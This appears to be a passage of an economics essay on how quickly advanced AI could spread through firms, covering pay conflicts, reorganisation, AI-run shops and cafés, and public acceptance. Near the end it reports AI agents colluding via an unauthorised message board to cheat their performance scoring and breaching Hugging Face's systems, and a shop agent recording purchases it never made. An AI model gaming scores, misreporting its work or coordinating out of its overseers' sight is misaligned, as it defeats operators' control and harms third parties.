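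That firm paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, while more than 90 percent of firms paid only by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, so a cutter on piece rates lost income and the owner kept all the savings. Owners who had not adopted the die named employee resistance as the main reason. Some cutters had told them the die did not work well.

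The researchers tested this explanation in September 2013 with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded 16 firms of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. They gave the other 15 the same reminder, explained the conflict over pay to the owner, and offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings if they showed the owner they could use the die. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 firms with the bonus offer had adopted the die, compared with none of the other 13.

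The two bonuses came to $270, and the die would save the median firm about $413 a month, so an owner could have paid the bonuses and recovered the money in about three weeks. The researchers suggest that owners either had not thought of changing how they paid workers or expected the change to cause more trouble than it was worth.

With so few firms, the size of the effect is uncertain. The treatment also combined the bonus with an explanation to the owner, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The researchers argue that only drawing attention to the die does not explain the result.

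AI inside the firm would remove the misinformation more easily than the conflict behind it. An owner with an AI adviser could have checked the cutters' reports against the pattern's geometry and the firm's leather purchases. The adviser could also have proposed the bonus, since the arithmetic is simple. But the cutters would still have had to accept the new terms, and the owner would have had to keep to them.

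The conflict could be worse with AI. The die threatened to lower cutters' pay for a while and would, if anything, have slightly increased demand for their skills. But an accountant asked to help teach an AI system their job may expect to lose that job, and a bonus of one month's pay would not make up for the loss. Managers who advise on whether to adopt AI may also be advising on whether to replace themselves. Firms could avoid the problem where AI can do the whole job without help, but they would still depend on employees for unwritten local knowledge. Much of this obstacle would therefore remain as long as people hold knowledge or authority that the firm needs.

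### How firms have reorganised around AI

Recent evidence suggests that firms began to adjust soon after generative AI appeared, mostly in small ways. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study in *Management Science*, followed job advertisements from 1,820 listed American companies for twelve months before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It compared firms by how much their work overlapped with generative AI's abilities.

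The more exposed firms reduced their demand for coordination skills by 21.3 percent and for skills in dividing work into tasks by 23 percent. Demand for monitoring skills also fell. The study found no significant change in demand for people who assign tasks to staff, design incentives or resolve conflicts. The declines grew after the release of GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023.

Job advertisements show what a firm expects to need, and the study presents its results as early signals of reorganisation. Interest rates were also rising in these months, which may have affected hiring at exposed firms more than at others. Still, the pattern fits the cases above. Firms sought fewer people to do routine organising, which AI can take over, but kept seeking people who could settle disputes over who does what and how they are rewarded.

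*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence from Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that Danish firms adopting AI mainly rearranged tasks among their existing staff and did not cut jobs. This resembles how factories replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the shafts, although it may also be a first step towards larger changes.

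In Friebel and colleagues' model, a firm's workforce can take years to settle after AI makes it more productive. Juniors learn by working, and some of them become seniors each year. Suppose, for example, that firms employ 100 seniors and 200 juniors to do 400 tasks a year, with each senior doing two tasks and each junior one. Each year a fifth of the seniors leave and a tenth of the juniors become seniors. If AI doubles everyone's output, the 100 seniors can do all the work, so the firms need no juniors that year. The next year 80 seniors remain, and the firms need 40 juniors. They need 64 juniors the year after and 78 the year after that, and the workforce eventually settles at 50 seniors and 100 juniors.

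Firms can swing between too many seniors and too few when learning is faster or the difference in output between juniors and seniors is larger. Firms have to wait for new seniors because people take time to gain experience, so advanced AI that could do a senior's work would remove the wait. Less capable AI could make the wait worse by replacing the juniors who would later become seniors.

*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) argues that organisation has already replaced model quality as the main obstacle to adopting AI in large companies. Costa cites a 2025 study from the MIT research group Project NANDA, in which about 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. Costa describes six stages a project has to pass: choosing a model, connecting it to the company's systems, setting up oversight, redesigning the work, getting employees to use it and producing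 a financial result. If 60 percent of the projects that reached each stage passed it, about 5 percent (0.6^6) would pass all six.

This arithmetic shows that modest losses at each stage could produce the 95 percent figure, but not that they did. Costa's own rates are also illustrative, and Costa works for HCLTech, an IT services company, and has led projects of this kind there. The argument also assumes that the model's quality matters only at the first stage. A better model could connect itself to the company's databases and do some of the redesign, which would raise the success rate at later stages. If the rate rose from 60 to 90 percent at every stage, 53 percent of projects would succeed.

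### Managers' attention

Even after a firm finishes a plan, somebody has to approve it. AT&T's head office had to persuade the managers of its regional companies, who doubted that automatic switches would be reliable or save money. Amodei's example of a large company buying Claude Code involves a similar chain of approvals.

*Skill Deprioritization* treats an organisation as a queue in which problems arrive at random and wait for someone to solve them. In the simplest queue of this kind, with one manager, the average time from a proposal's arrival to a decision is:

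time = 1 / (decisions the manager can make per week − proposals arriving per week)

If a manager can make 10 decisions a week and receives 9 proposals a week, each proposal waits a week on average from arrival to decision. If AI prepares the papers so well that the manager can make 20 decisions a week, the average falls to 1/11 of a week, or less than half a working day. But AI would also find more things to improve. If it sent the manager 19.5 proposals a week, the average would rise to two weeks, twice as long as before the firm had AI. If it sent more than 20 a week, the backlog would grow without limit.

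AI therefore removes this obstacle only if owners let it make decisions as well as prepare them. They could start by letting it approve changes that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a new invoice layout, and leave larger ones to people. The firm would make small improvements within hours. A complete redesign, like the ones that produced the gains of the 1920s, would still have to wait for managers to approve it, unless the owners let AI approve that too.

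## New firms run by AI

Founders of a new firm have no existing organisation to change, so they can choose equipment, staff and procedures that suit a new technology from the start. Advanced AI could therefore spread through new firms even if existing ones took decades to reorganise. How fast it spread would depend on how many founders designed their firms around AI and how quickly those firms won customers from older ones.

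### From water mills to steam mills

New mills led the move from water power to steam in American flour and lumber milling during the nineteenth century. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, followed individual mills through surviving manufacturing census records from 1850 to 1880. New mills were four times as likely as existing water mills to use steam, even though steam suited large mills best and the larger existing mills had much to gain from it.

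Incumbents held back mainly because of money they had already spent. The economists estimate that it cost a mill about two months' revenue to switch. About 90 percent of this was the value of water equipment that was fixed to the mill and hard to resell.

Suppose a waterwheel costs $1,000 to install, a steam engine costs $1,500, and steam would earn a large mill $800 more over the life of the equipment. A new large mill pays $500 extra for steam and gains $800, so it chooses steam. A large mill that already has a wheel would pay the full $1,500 to gain the same $800, so it keeps the wheel.

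Closures alone didn't solve this problem, even though only 2 percent of the mills working in 1880 had existed in 1850. A steam engine was expensive even for a small mill, so many small new mills opened with water power. In the example, a small mill that would earn only $300 more from steam is better off installing a water wheel. If it later grows until steam would earn it $800 more, it is in the same position as the old large mill and doesn't switch. Hornbeck and colleagues call this recurring lock-in.

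How fast a technology spreads can depend heavily on what new firms choose. Suppose all mills initially use water power, no mill ever switches, and four in five close every ten years and are replaced by new ones. If every new mill chose steam, the share using water would fall to 20 percent after ten years and 4 percent after twenty. If half of the new mills chose water, the share would still be just over 50 percent after thirty years.

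The economists also simulated a technology that was cheap to install but more expensive to run. Switching cost as much as before, but the technology spread fast because small new mills chose it from the start. Advanced AI could be similar. Renting an AI accountant for an hour takes less money up front than hiring a person, so even very small firms could start with AI. Lock-in could still recur while AI is not good enough for some of the work. A founder who hires twenty people in 2027 to do that work will, by 2030, run an established firm with its own staff and procedures to change.

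The steam study is weaker evidence about the cost of reorganisation. A mill worked in much the same way whether water or steam turned its machinery, so the study mostly measures the cost of abandoning equipment. An office has less equipment to abandon and more working habits to change, so the figure of two months' revenue may be a poor guide to the cost of reorganising one.

Incumbents can also hesitate because a new product would take sales from their old one. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) models hard disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998 to weigh this fear against incumbents' desire to move before their rivals and differences in cost. An accounting firm that bills by the hour has the same conflict. If it sold accounts prepared by AI at a tenth of the price, many of its clients would ask for them, whereas an entrant has no hourly fees to lose.

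### Patel's argument that firms could copy themselves

A successful firm today cannot copy itself, because it has to staff any new branch with people who don't know what its existing staff know. Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that this limit would disappear if every worker and manager were an AI.

An AI-run firm could copy whole teams as well as individual skills. If a small team had built one good product, the firm could set a thousand copies of that team to work on a thousand projects, with the same division of labour. It could also copy its managers. Google's chief executive cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so the company has about 30,000 middle managers. Patel imagines replacing them with copies of a single AI chief executive, which would review all the code, answer customers and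 conduct negotiations, following one plan. The copies would pass what they learned to a central system, which would produce better copies.

Patel discusses the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why today's companies are not all descendants of one superb company of fifty years ago. Branwen's answer is that companies are made up of people, who can't be copied. Markets eliminate bad firms without reproducing good ones. If investors could copy the best AI-run firm, including its culture and unwritten knowledge, each round of competition would start with copies of the previous winner.

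How much each round improved firms would depend on how closely profits reflected quality. Suppose 100 AI-run delivery firms plan their routes in different ways, and their profit margins have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The ten most profitable firms would beat the average by about 17.5 points. If luck caused two-thirds of the variance, copies of those ten would beat the average by only about 6 points, which would still be a very large gain for one round. But each round would have to last long enough to tell which firms were doing well, which might take weeks in delivery and many years in life insurance.

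Patel does not expect a single firm to take over everything. AI would make it easier to coordinate work inside a firm, so firms would grow. But a firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and only profits and losses reliably correct them. Patel was 25 percent sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

### How long replacement would take

Even much better firms need time to displace the old ones. Suppose entrants have a share s of a market, incumbents have the rest, and the ratio of their sales, s/(1 − s), grows by a factor r every year. Entrants then follow the logistic curve described earlier, with ln(r) as its speed b, and the time it takes to get from a share s₀ to a share s₁ is:

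years = [ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))] / ln(r)

At 0.1 percent of the market the ratio is 1/999, and at 50 percent it is 1. The numerator is therefore ln 999, or about 6.9, and the time is 6.9/ln(r) years.

| Yearly growth in the ratio of sales (r) | Years from 0.1% to 50% | Years from 0.1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 38 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |

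An r of 1.2 means, for example, that entrants grow by 20 percent a year while incumbents' sales stay level. At that speed, adoption through new firms would be no faster than the electrification of factories was. Patel is in effect arguing that r would be much higher.

An r of 10 becomes harder to sustain as entrants grow. In a market worth $100 billion a year, their sales would rise from $100 million to $1 billion in the first year and $9 billion in the second. In the third year they would have to add $41 billion, and incumbents would lose 45 percent of their sales. If incumbents' customers had three-year contracts, so that only a third could leave each year, entrants would pass half of the market in the fourth year instead of the third, a modest delay. Factories, trained robots or licences that took longer to obtain would reduce r by more.

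The calculation also leaves out the time before entrants reach 0.1 percent of the market. A shop with sales of $100,000 has 0.0001 percent of a $100 billion market. At r = 2, growing a thousandfold to reach 0.1 percent takes another ten years, as long as growing from there to half the market. Copying could shorten this early stage the most, because investors could open hundreds of shops as soon as one made money.

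### When AI ran a shop

Small experiments have tested whether a firm run by AI would make money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its model Claude, named Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes far below cost. In June 2025 Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". Andon Labs, the start-up that ran the experiment with Anthropic, had several such agents by then. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

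By December 2025, the business rarely had a losing week, and it had added machines in New York and London. Newer models were one reason for the fewer losses, but Anthropic had also given Claudius better tools, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Several things changed at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

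An Anthropic experiment provides a small test of the idea that firms could copy managers. Anthropic appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline on the AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Anthropic thinks the manager had the same blind spots as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same model. A separate agent that only designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods was more successful.

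In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told a conference that he doubted people could run the vending machine much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His company has a commercial interest in AI-run businesses, but the machine's record had clearly improved since the previous August. Andon Labs has since given AI agents harder businesses to run, with worse results.

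One is a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April 2026. PBS reports that baristas make the coffee while an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, handles nearly everything else. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona started competently. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and sometimes forgot to order bread. Petersson's colleague Hanna Petersson said Mona lost track of earlier orders because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at once.

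Within about four weeks, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. In November it was still losing money. According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. The early sales averaged about $200 a day, more than ten coffees would bring in, so some of the first customers probably came out of curiosity.

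Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an agent called Luna, has a similar record. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after five months. Customers had to order from Luna by telephone even when a clerk was at the counter. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

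These businesses are too few to show how AI compares with human managers. Andon Labs did not open a second café with a human manager and the same budget, and many new cafés lose money whoever runs them. With ten customers a day, a full-time manager's wages would have exceeded the café's revenue, so AI may still have been the cheaper manager.

The café's AI has to check stock, staff and messages even on a day with no customers. This makes the café similar to the small steam mill, whose engine cost nearly as much as a large mill's. Unless the cost of these checks falls, or one agent can manage many cafés, AI management would spread first among larger businesses, and some founders of small businesses would still start with people.

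### Teams of agents on work that a computer can check

Digital work with a clear test of success should suit teams of agents much better than running a café does. For example, when agents write a long mathematical proof in the language Lean, a program checks every step, so they learn at once whether a step is right, without waiting for a customer or a manager.

Automatic checking makes it much easier to divide the work. One agent can use another's result without reviewing how it was produced, because Lean has already verified it. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and agents get each one right 99 percent of the time. Without checks, the whole project has a 0.99^1000 chance of being correct, or about 0.004 percent. If a program finds each mistake immediately and an agent retries that step, the team finishes the project after about 1,010 step attempts.

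No program can check a café's decisions the way one can check a proof. Nobody can prove that 6,000 napkins are too many, and the owner finds out only after the money is spent. Programs can check more of the work at firms that sell software, data analysis or engineering calculations, so new AI-run firms should be able to grow in those fields first. Even these firms have to find out what customers want, which no program can check.

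### What founders have chosen to delegate

Founders decide how much of a new firm AI runs, and in the known cases they have kept control where mistakes are expensive. Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system, so a person had to make every purchase. Andon Labs formally employs the workers in its San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay. The reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that people still had to approve the decisions of Luna, the shop's AI, and a clerk said it was almost as if he ran the shop while an AI kept a checklist. When Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described the shop in April, Luna was in charge of hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves.

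Other founders have chosen businesses with less physical work. Light Anchor, a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, uses agents to run online shops. Its founders plan to have the agents record every advertisement, negotiation and customer complaint in one place, so that each new shop can use what was learned from earlier ones. They argue that firms staffed by people don't do this because writing everything down costs more than it is worth. The plan is a small-scale version of Patel's copied firm, but the only evidence for it so far is the founders' own pitch.

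In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering its software to other businesses as a research preview with a waiting list. The software gives AI agents access to email, telephone, banking and a web browser. If some founders let the agents run whole firms while others required human approval at every step, comparing their results would show how much human control slows a firm down and how many mistakes it prevents.

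### Can agents organise themselves?

A new firm run by AI still has to organise its work, even though it avoids having to reorganise an old firm. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) distinguishes the technical difficulty of a task from its organisational difficulty, which comes from depending on other people or systems. In the paper's example, a personnel officer has to determine employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the handbook and the merger agreement may disagree, some records are confidential, and the officer has to ask the right people in the right order as a deadline approaches.

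The researchers name six sources of this difficulty. An AI-run firm would reduce most of them without removing them.

| Source of difficulty | Example in a firm run by people | What could change in an AI-run firm |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence between tasks | Production waits for a design | Waits become shorter, but agents can still do incompatible work |
| Scattered information | Each department has its own records | Agents share one record, but suppliers and customers keep theirs |
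| Authority | A manager has to approve a purchase | Owners set limits in advance, but have to choose them well |
| Timing | A reply comes after the deadline | Agents reply in seconds, but outsiders may not |
| Conflicting aims | A bonus rewards unprofitable sales | Agents have no pay to protect, but may have badly chosen targets |
| Changing conditions | A supplier raises prices during planning | Agents make a new plan at once, if they notice |

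Existing tests provide little evidence of how well AI handles such conditions. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23 percent, were described as including any of the six conditions, and about half of those included only one. Among benchmarks published in 2026, the share was 33 percent. High scores on the other benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that AI can run a firm. They are not evidence that it can't, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks.

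Andon Labs' agents had organisational trouble. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked one of them to buy supplies for the June conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before. Petersson said such agents work well on one task but struggle with a hundred at once. Extra copies would help only if they shared accurate records. Otherwise, two of them could promise the last item in stock to different customers.

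Defenders of Patel's argument can reply that much organisational difficulty comes from human limits. Employees can't read every document in the firm, they take days to answer, and they have their own careers to consider. An entrant could give all its agents the same records and design the firm around them. Ordinary methods of organisation also seem to work for AI. BCG's *The AI-Only Firm of the Future* (2025) reports that studies of AI-only teams found the highest productivity where agents specialised and coordinated, which fits Anthropic's experience with its separate agent for branded goods.

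Barres and colleagues themselves describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to work together to cheat the scoring of their performance. In the process, they breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a thousand agents can organise themselves without managers. It also weakens Patel's claim that employees' private aims would stop being a problem, because these agents cooperated against the wishes of the company that ran them. Patel recognises a version of this danger, in which AI managers know everything about a firm and its shareholders know almost nothing.

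Owners who fear this would limit what agents may do without approval, and the firm could then work only as fast as its supervisors. How fast new AI-run firms could grow therefore depends partly on whether the agents can coordinate and whether owners can trust them.

### What entrants need from outside

A well-organised new firm still needs customers. Mona could hire baristas and open accounts with wholesalers within weeks, but it could not make people in Stockholm change where they bought coffee. A lower price would help most where customers often compare offers, as with flights, and least where they rarely think about switching, as with bank accounts.

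Suppliers also limit growth. An entrant that wants half of a market needs half of the raw materials, vehicles and electricians that serve it, and incumbents have already reserved many of these. The entrant can outbid them, but this uses up some of its cost advantage. Where suppliers are bound by multi-year contracts, it may have to wait for those contracts to expire.

How fast a business can grow depends heavily on how much capital it needs. Suppose an entrant earns a profit of 10 cents on each dollar of sales and reinvests all of it. If each extra dollar of yearly sales requires 50 cents of equipment and stock, the firm can grow by 20 percent a year and would take about 34 years to go from 0.1 percent to half of a market of constant size. An online service that needed only 5 cents could triple its sales every year and reach half the market in under six years. Outside investors could speed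 up both, but they would want to see results first. In the $100 billion market with r = 10, they would have to supply about $20 billion in the third year alone if the business needed 50 cents per dollar of sales.

Data could favour established firms. Patel points out that once anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's remaining advantage is what it alone knows. General Motors could employ the equal of every Tesla engineer and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving records behind it. An insurer's decades of claims data would give it a similar advantage. In the fictional history *Looking back from 2041*, the largest companies start most of the successful AI-run firms because they have the most data on which management methods work. The first firms without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. A few years later, competitors that are slow to automate begin to go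 out of business.

Entrants also need sites, and a landlord needs a tenant with legal authority to sign a lease, so the founders of Andon Labs signed the three-year lease for the San Francisco shop. Good sites for shops, warehouses and ports are scarce, and incumbents occupy many of them. An entrant could obtain sites, customers and data together by buying an incumbent, and investors might prefer this to years of competition. But the buyer would also acquire the incumbent's staff, contracts and old software, and have to reorganise them.

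## Acceptance by customers, workers and the public

Firms run by AI would still depend on people they do not employ. Customers may distrust their products, workers elsewhere in the industry may be able to block them, and neighbours may object to their buildings.

### Passengers and the automatic lift

Many buyers put off trying a product until they trust it, and they often treat other people's use of it as evidence that it is safe. Lifts without an operator appeared in about 1900. According to Henn (2015, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*), passengers stepped in, saw nobody at the controls and walked out to look for the operator.

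In 1945 New York's lift operators went on strike, which kept 1.5 million office workers from work and cost the city $100 million in taxes. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry set out to reassure passengers. Its advertisements showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding safely. A recorded voice told passengers what to do, and a large red button let them stop the lift. According to Henn, automatic lifts took more than 50 years to go from invention to general acceptance.

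Distrust accounts for only part of that time. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* explains that the first automatic lifts suited private houses and small apartment buildings, so the owner of an office tower had little reason to buy one. The company history *Otis Elevator Company Inc* describes the lifts of the mid-1950s as large and fast, able to adjust to traffic and to skip floors when full. Otis expected each one to save $7,000 a year in wages, and in 1956 it did about $20 million of work converting manual lifts to automatic ones. Once the lifts were good and owners had a strong reason to buy them, passengers seem to have accepted them in about a decade.

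### Dockworkers and automated ports

Workers who expect to lose from a technology can bargain over it, strike or withhold their cooperation. In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers at American Atlantic and Gulf ports went on strike for three days. They went back to work after employers offered a 62 percent pay rise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. But the truce would last only if the two sides agreed on automation by 15 January 2025.

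The two sides reached a contract agreement a week before the deadline. Fortune (2025), citing an unnamed source, reported that ports would have more freedom to introduce new technology but would have to hire workers when they did. The contract rules out fully automated terminals and equipment, which Supply Chain Dive (2025) defines as those that involve no human interaction. Nearly 99 percent of union members who voted approved the contract, according to ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025), and it runs until 30 September 2030.

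If AI and robots could run an entire terminal by 2027, these ports would have to wait three more years or pay the union to reopen the contract. The dockworkers could get these terms because one contract covers ports along two coasts, so shipping companies cannot easily avoid those ports. Accountants lack this power because a client can send its books to an AI-run firm in another city. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey, co-run by an AI vendor, in which 29 percent of workers admitted doing so. Employees can obstruct their own employer in this way, but they can't slow a competitor that has no employees.

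### Neighbours and data centres

Data centres bring residents noise, building work and fears of higher electricity bills, while most of the benefits go to people elsewhere. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The group counted 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

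*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives third-quarter figures from another firm, Relae, which counted only cancellations. Community opposition stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments refused permission for seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew five. The withdrawals are the clearest examples of social lag, because a refusal or a ban is already a formal rule.

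On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided nearly 40 local measures on data centres. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77 percent of voters rejected development and that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives.

The opposition has not stopped the industry from growing. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article on the property company's market figures, reports record construction in the first half of 2026. Capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 gigawatts, yet only 1.4 percent was vacant. A developer turned away by one town can often build in another, and customers can use a data centre hundreds of miles away. Local opposition therefore slows AI's spread mainly by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, which would delay the least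 valuable uses first.

### What opinion polls predict

In a poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent chose "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

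In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about the pace of AI's advance. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 2 percent too slowly and 19 percent at about the right pace, while 16 percent were unsure. In a May poll described by YouGov (2026), 71 percent said "too fast".

These opinions do not keep people from using AI. In the Pew survey, 49 percent of adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Sixty percent read the AI summaries above search results and 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 23 percent did both. Adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI, yet 48 percent expected it to harm society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never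 use AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025.

Poll questions about the pace of AI concern the whole country, so the answers are a better guide to how people will vote than to what they will buy. One person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool without slowing AI down. A vote against a data centre requires almost no sacrifice from the voter and may stop the project.

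Experts can also misjudge what people will accept. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12 percent and the number of people who started work by 18 percent, and applicants rated both kinds of interview about equally. Professional recruiters had not predicted these results. Nearly four in five applicants given a choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, possibly because it was more convenient.

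These applicants wanted a job, and the interview was only a way to get one. They also knew, or could assume, that if they had no choice of interviewer, they might lose the job by refusing. The result is weak evidence about how a patient would choose a doctor, but it is a reason for caution in inferring behaviour from attitudes.

### How advanced AI could shorten the wait

Better and cheaper products would remove many objections. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 percent when asked to imagine AI that did the job better than people and for less money.

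Buyers would still need evidence that the AI was better. If a service fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To be reasonably sure that an AI pharmacist makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 prescriptions, a cautious buyer would want to see about 30,000 prescriptions without such a mistake. A pharmacy that fills 100 a day would take 300 days to reach that number, while a thousand such pharmacies would take less than a day. But some people would have to agree to use the AI before this evidence existed.

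An AI-run firm could be that first user. Its purchasing system could test a new supplier's software within minutes and would have no habits to overcome. Customers also never notice much of what firms buy. Someone buying bread doesn't ask who prepared the bakery's accounts, so AI could take over accounting, logistics and purchasing without first winning the public's trust. It would still need that trust where households care how a firm makes the products they buy.

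Persuasion is a less certain way to shorten the delay. The lift industry's advertisements apparently worked, and AI could produce a different one for every nervous customer. But opponents could use the same tools, and an example from politics is discouraging. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that campaign groups aligned with the AI industry spent millions on the November elections with little success. One of them spent heavily in Ohio, where all ten towns and villages that a local campaign group supported voted to restrict large data centres.

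Compensation could be more effective, because AI that greatly reduces costs leaves more money to share. A dockworker who works 2,000 hours a year at $63 an hour earns $126,000. If a machine did the job for $26,000 a year, the port could pay the displaced worker 70 percent of the old wage, or $88,200, and still save $11,800 a year. The union might still refuse, because its members would have to trust the port to keep paying, and the offer does nothing for young people who hoped to work there.

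Money also affects whether neighbours accept a data centre. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it raised their electricity bill by $5 a month and to 12 percent if it raised the bill by $50. A developer that paid for its own power supply could avoid this loss of support. A $5 discount might not gain as many supporters as a $5 increase loses, since people often mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

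AI could draft such offers in an afternoon, but the people affected would still need time to discuss them. The dockworkers took almost seven weeks to approve their contract after negotiators agreed on it, even though nearly all the workers supported it.

### When people want a person

Some people object to AI in certain jobs however well it performs. Friis and Riley found that respondents rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists even when they imagined the AI as better and cheaper. This resistance applied to only a small group of occupations. In clerical and data entry work, respondents mostly cared about the result.

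Customers may prefer a human because they distrust the machine. Early lift passengers wanted an operator because they were afraid, and they stopped wanting one when the fear went away. But a parent who hires a nanny may want the child to bond with a person, and no safety record would change that. Distrust is not the reason for a preference if customers would still pay more for a person when they were sure that the AI's result was just as good.

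If people would prefer a human, the absence of AI is not a delay, because their preference lowers the ceiling on adoption in the logistic curve described earlier and leaves the speed unchanged. But the ceiling may be higher than surveys suggest. One in ten adults in the Pew survey already used chatbots for emotional support or advice, although therapy is one of the occupations Friis and Riley's respondents wanted to keep for people. These users may see a chatbot as an addition to human help, or as better than nothing when they cannot afford a therapist.

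Many services also combine work that customers want a person to do with work that AI could do. A therapy clinic could use AI from the start for most of its office work, such as appointments, bills and notes, while patients still talked to a human therapist.

### Cowen's case for a slow take-off

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people will hold back AI's economic effects however capable it becomes. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he is optimistic about the technology and expects it to spread faster than electricity did, but guesses that it will add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He gives a similar figure in a keynote linked from New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), with growth rising from about 2 to 2.5 percent. That increase would shorten the time an economy takes to double from about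 35 years to 28.

When some industries become more productive, their products get cheaper, and a larger share of spending goes to industries that have not improved. Suppose households spend half their money on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, and half on things it does not affect. If they keep buying the same amounts, their total bill falls by 45 percent, and the unaffected half now makes up 91 percent of it. Another tenfold fall in the price of the first half would cut the new bill by only about 8 percent. Cowen expects universities, government and other heavily subsidised sectors to be among the slow ones, and points to university faculty senate meetings as evidence.

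Cowen also applies the O-ring model to people and AI working together. In this model, the weakest member of a team can determine what the whole team achieves. A manager who has to approve all proposals limits a firm in this way, however fast AI prepares them. Cowen concludes that much of the additional intelligence will be wasted.

But as the AI improves, the firm loses more by keeping a human approver, so it has a stronger reason to let AI decide. Cowen's argument is therefore weaker for work that a firm can hand over completely, especially if an AI-run competitor already has. It is stronger for people whom no firm can replace, such as customers, patients and voters. The shift in spending also limits growth more than it limits adoption, because AI could spread through every industry where firms want it while the rest of the economy made up most of measured output.

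### Whether speed provokes resistance

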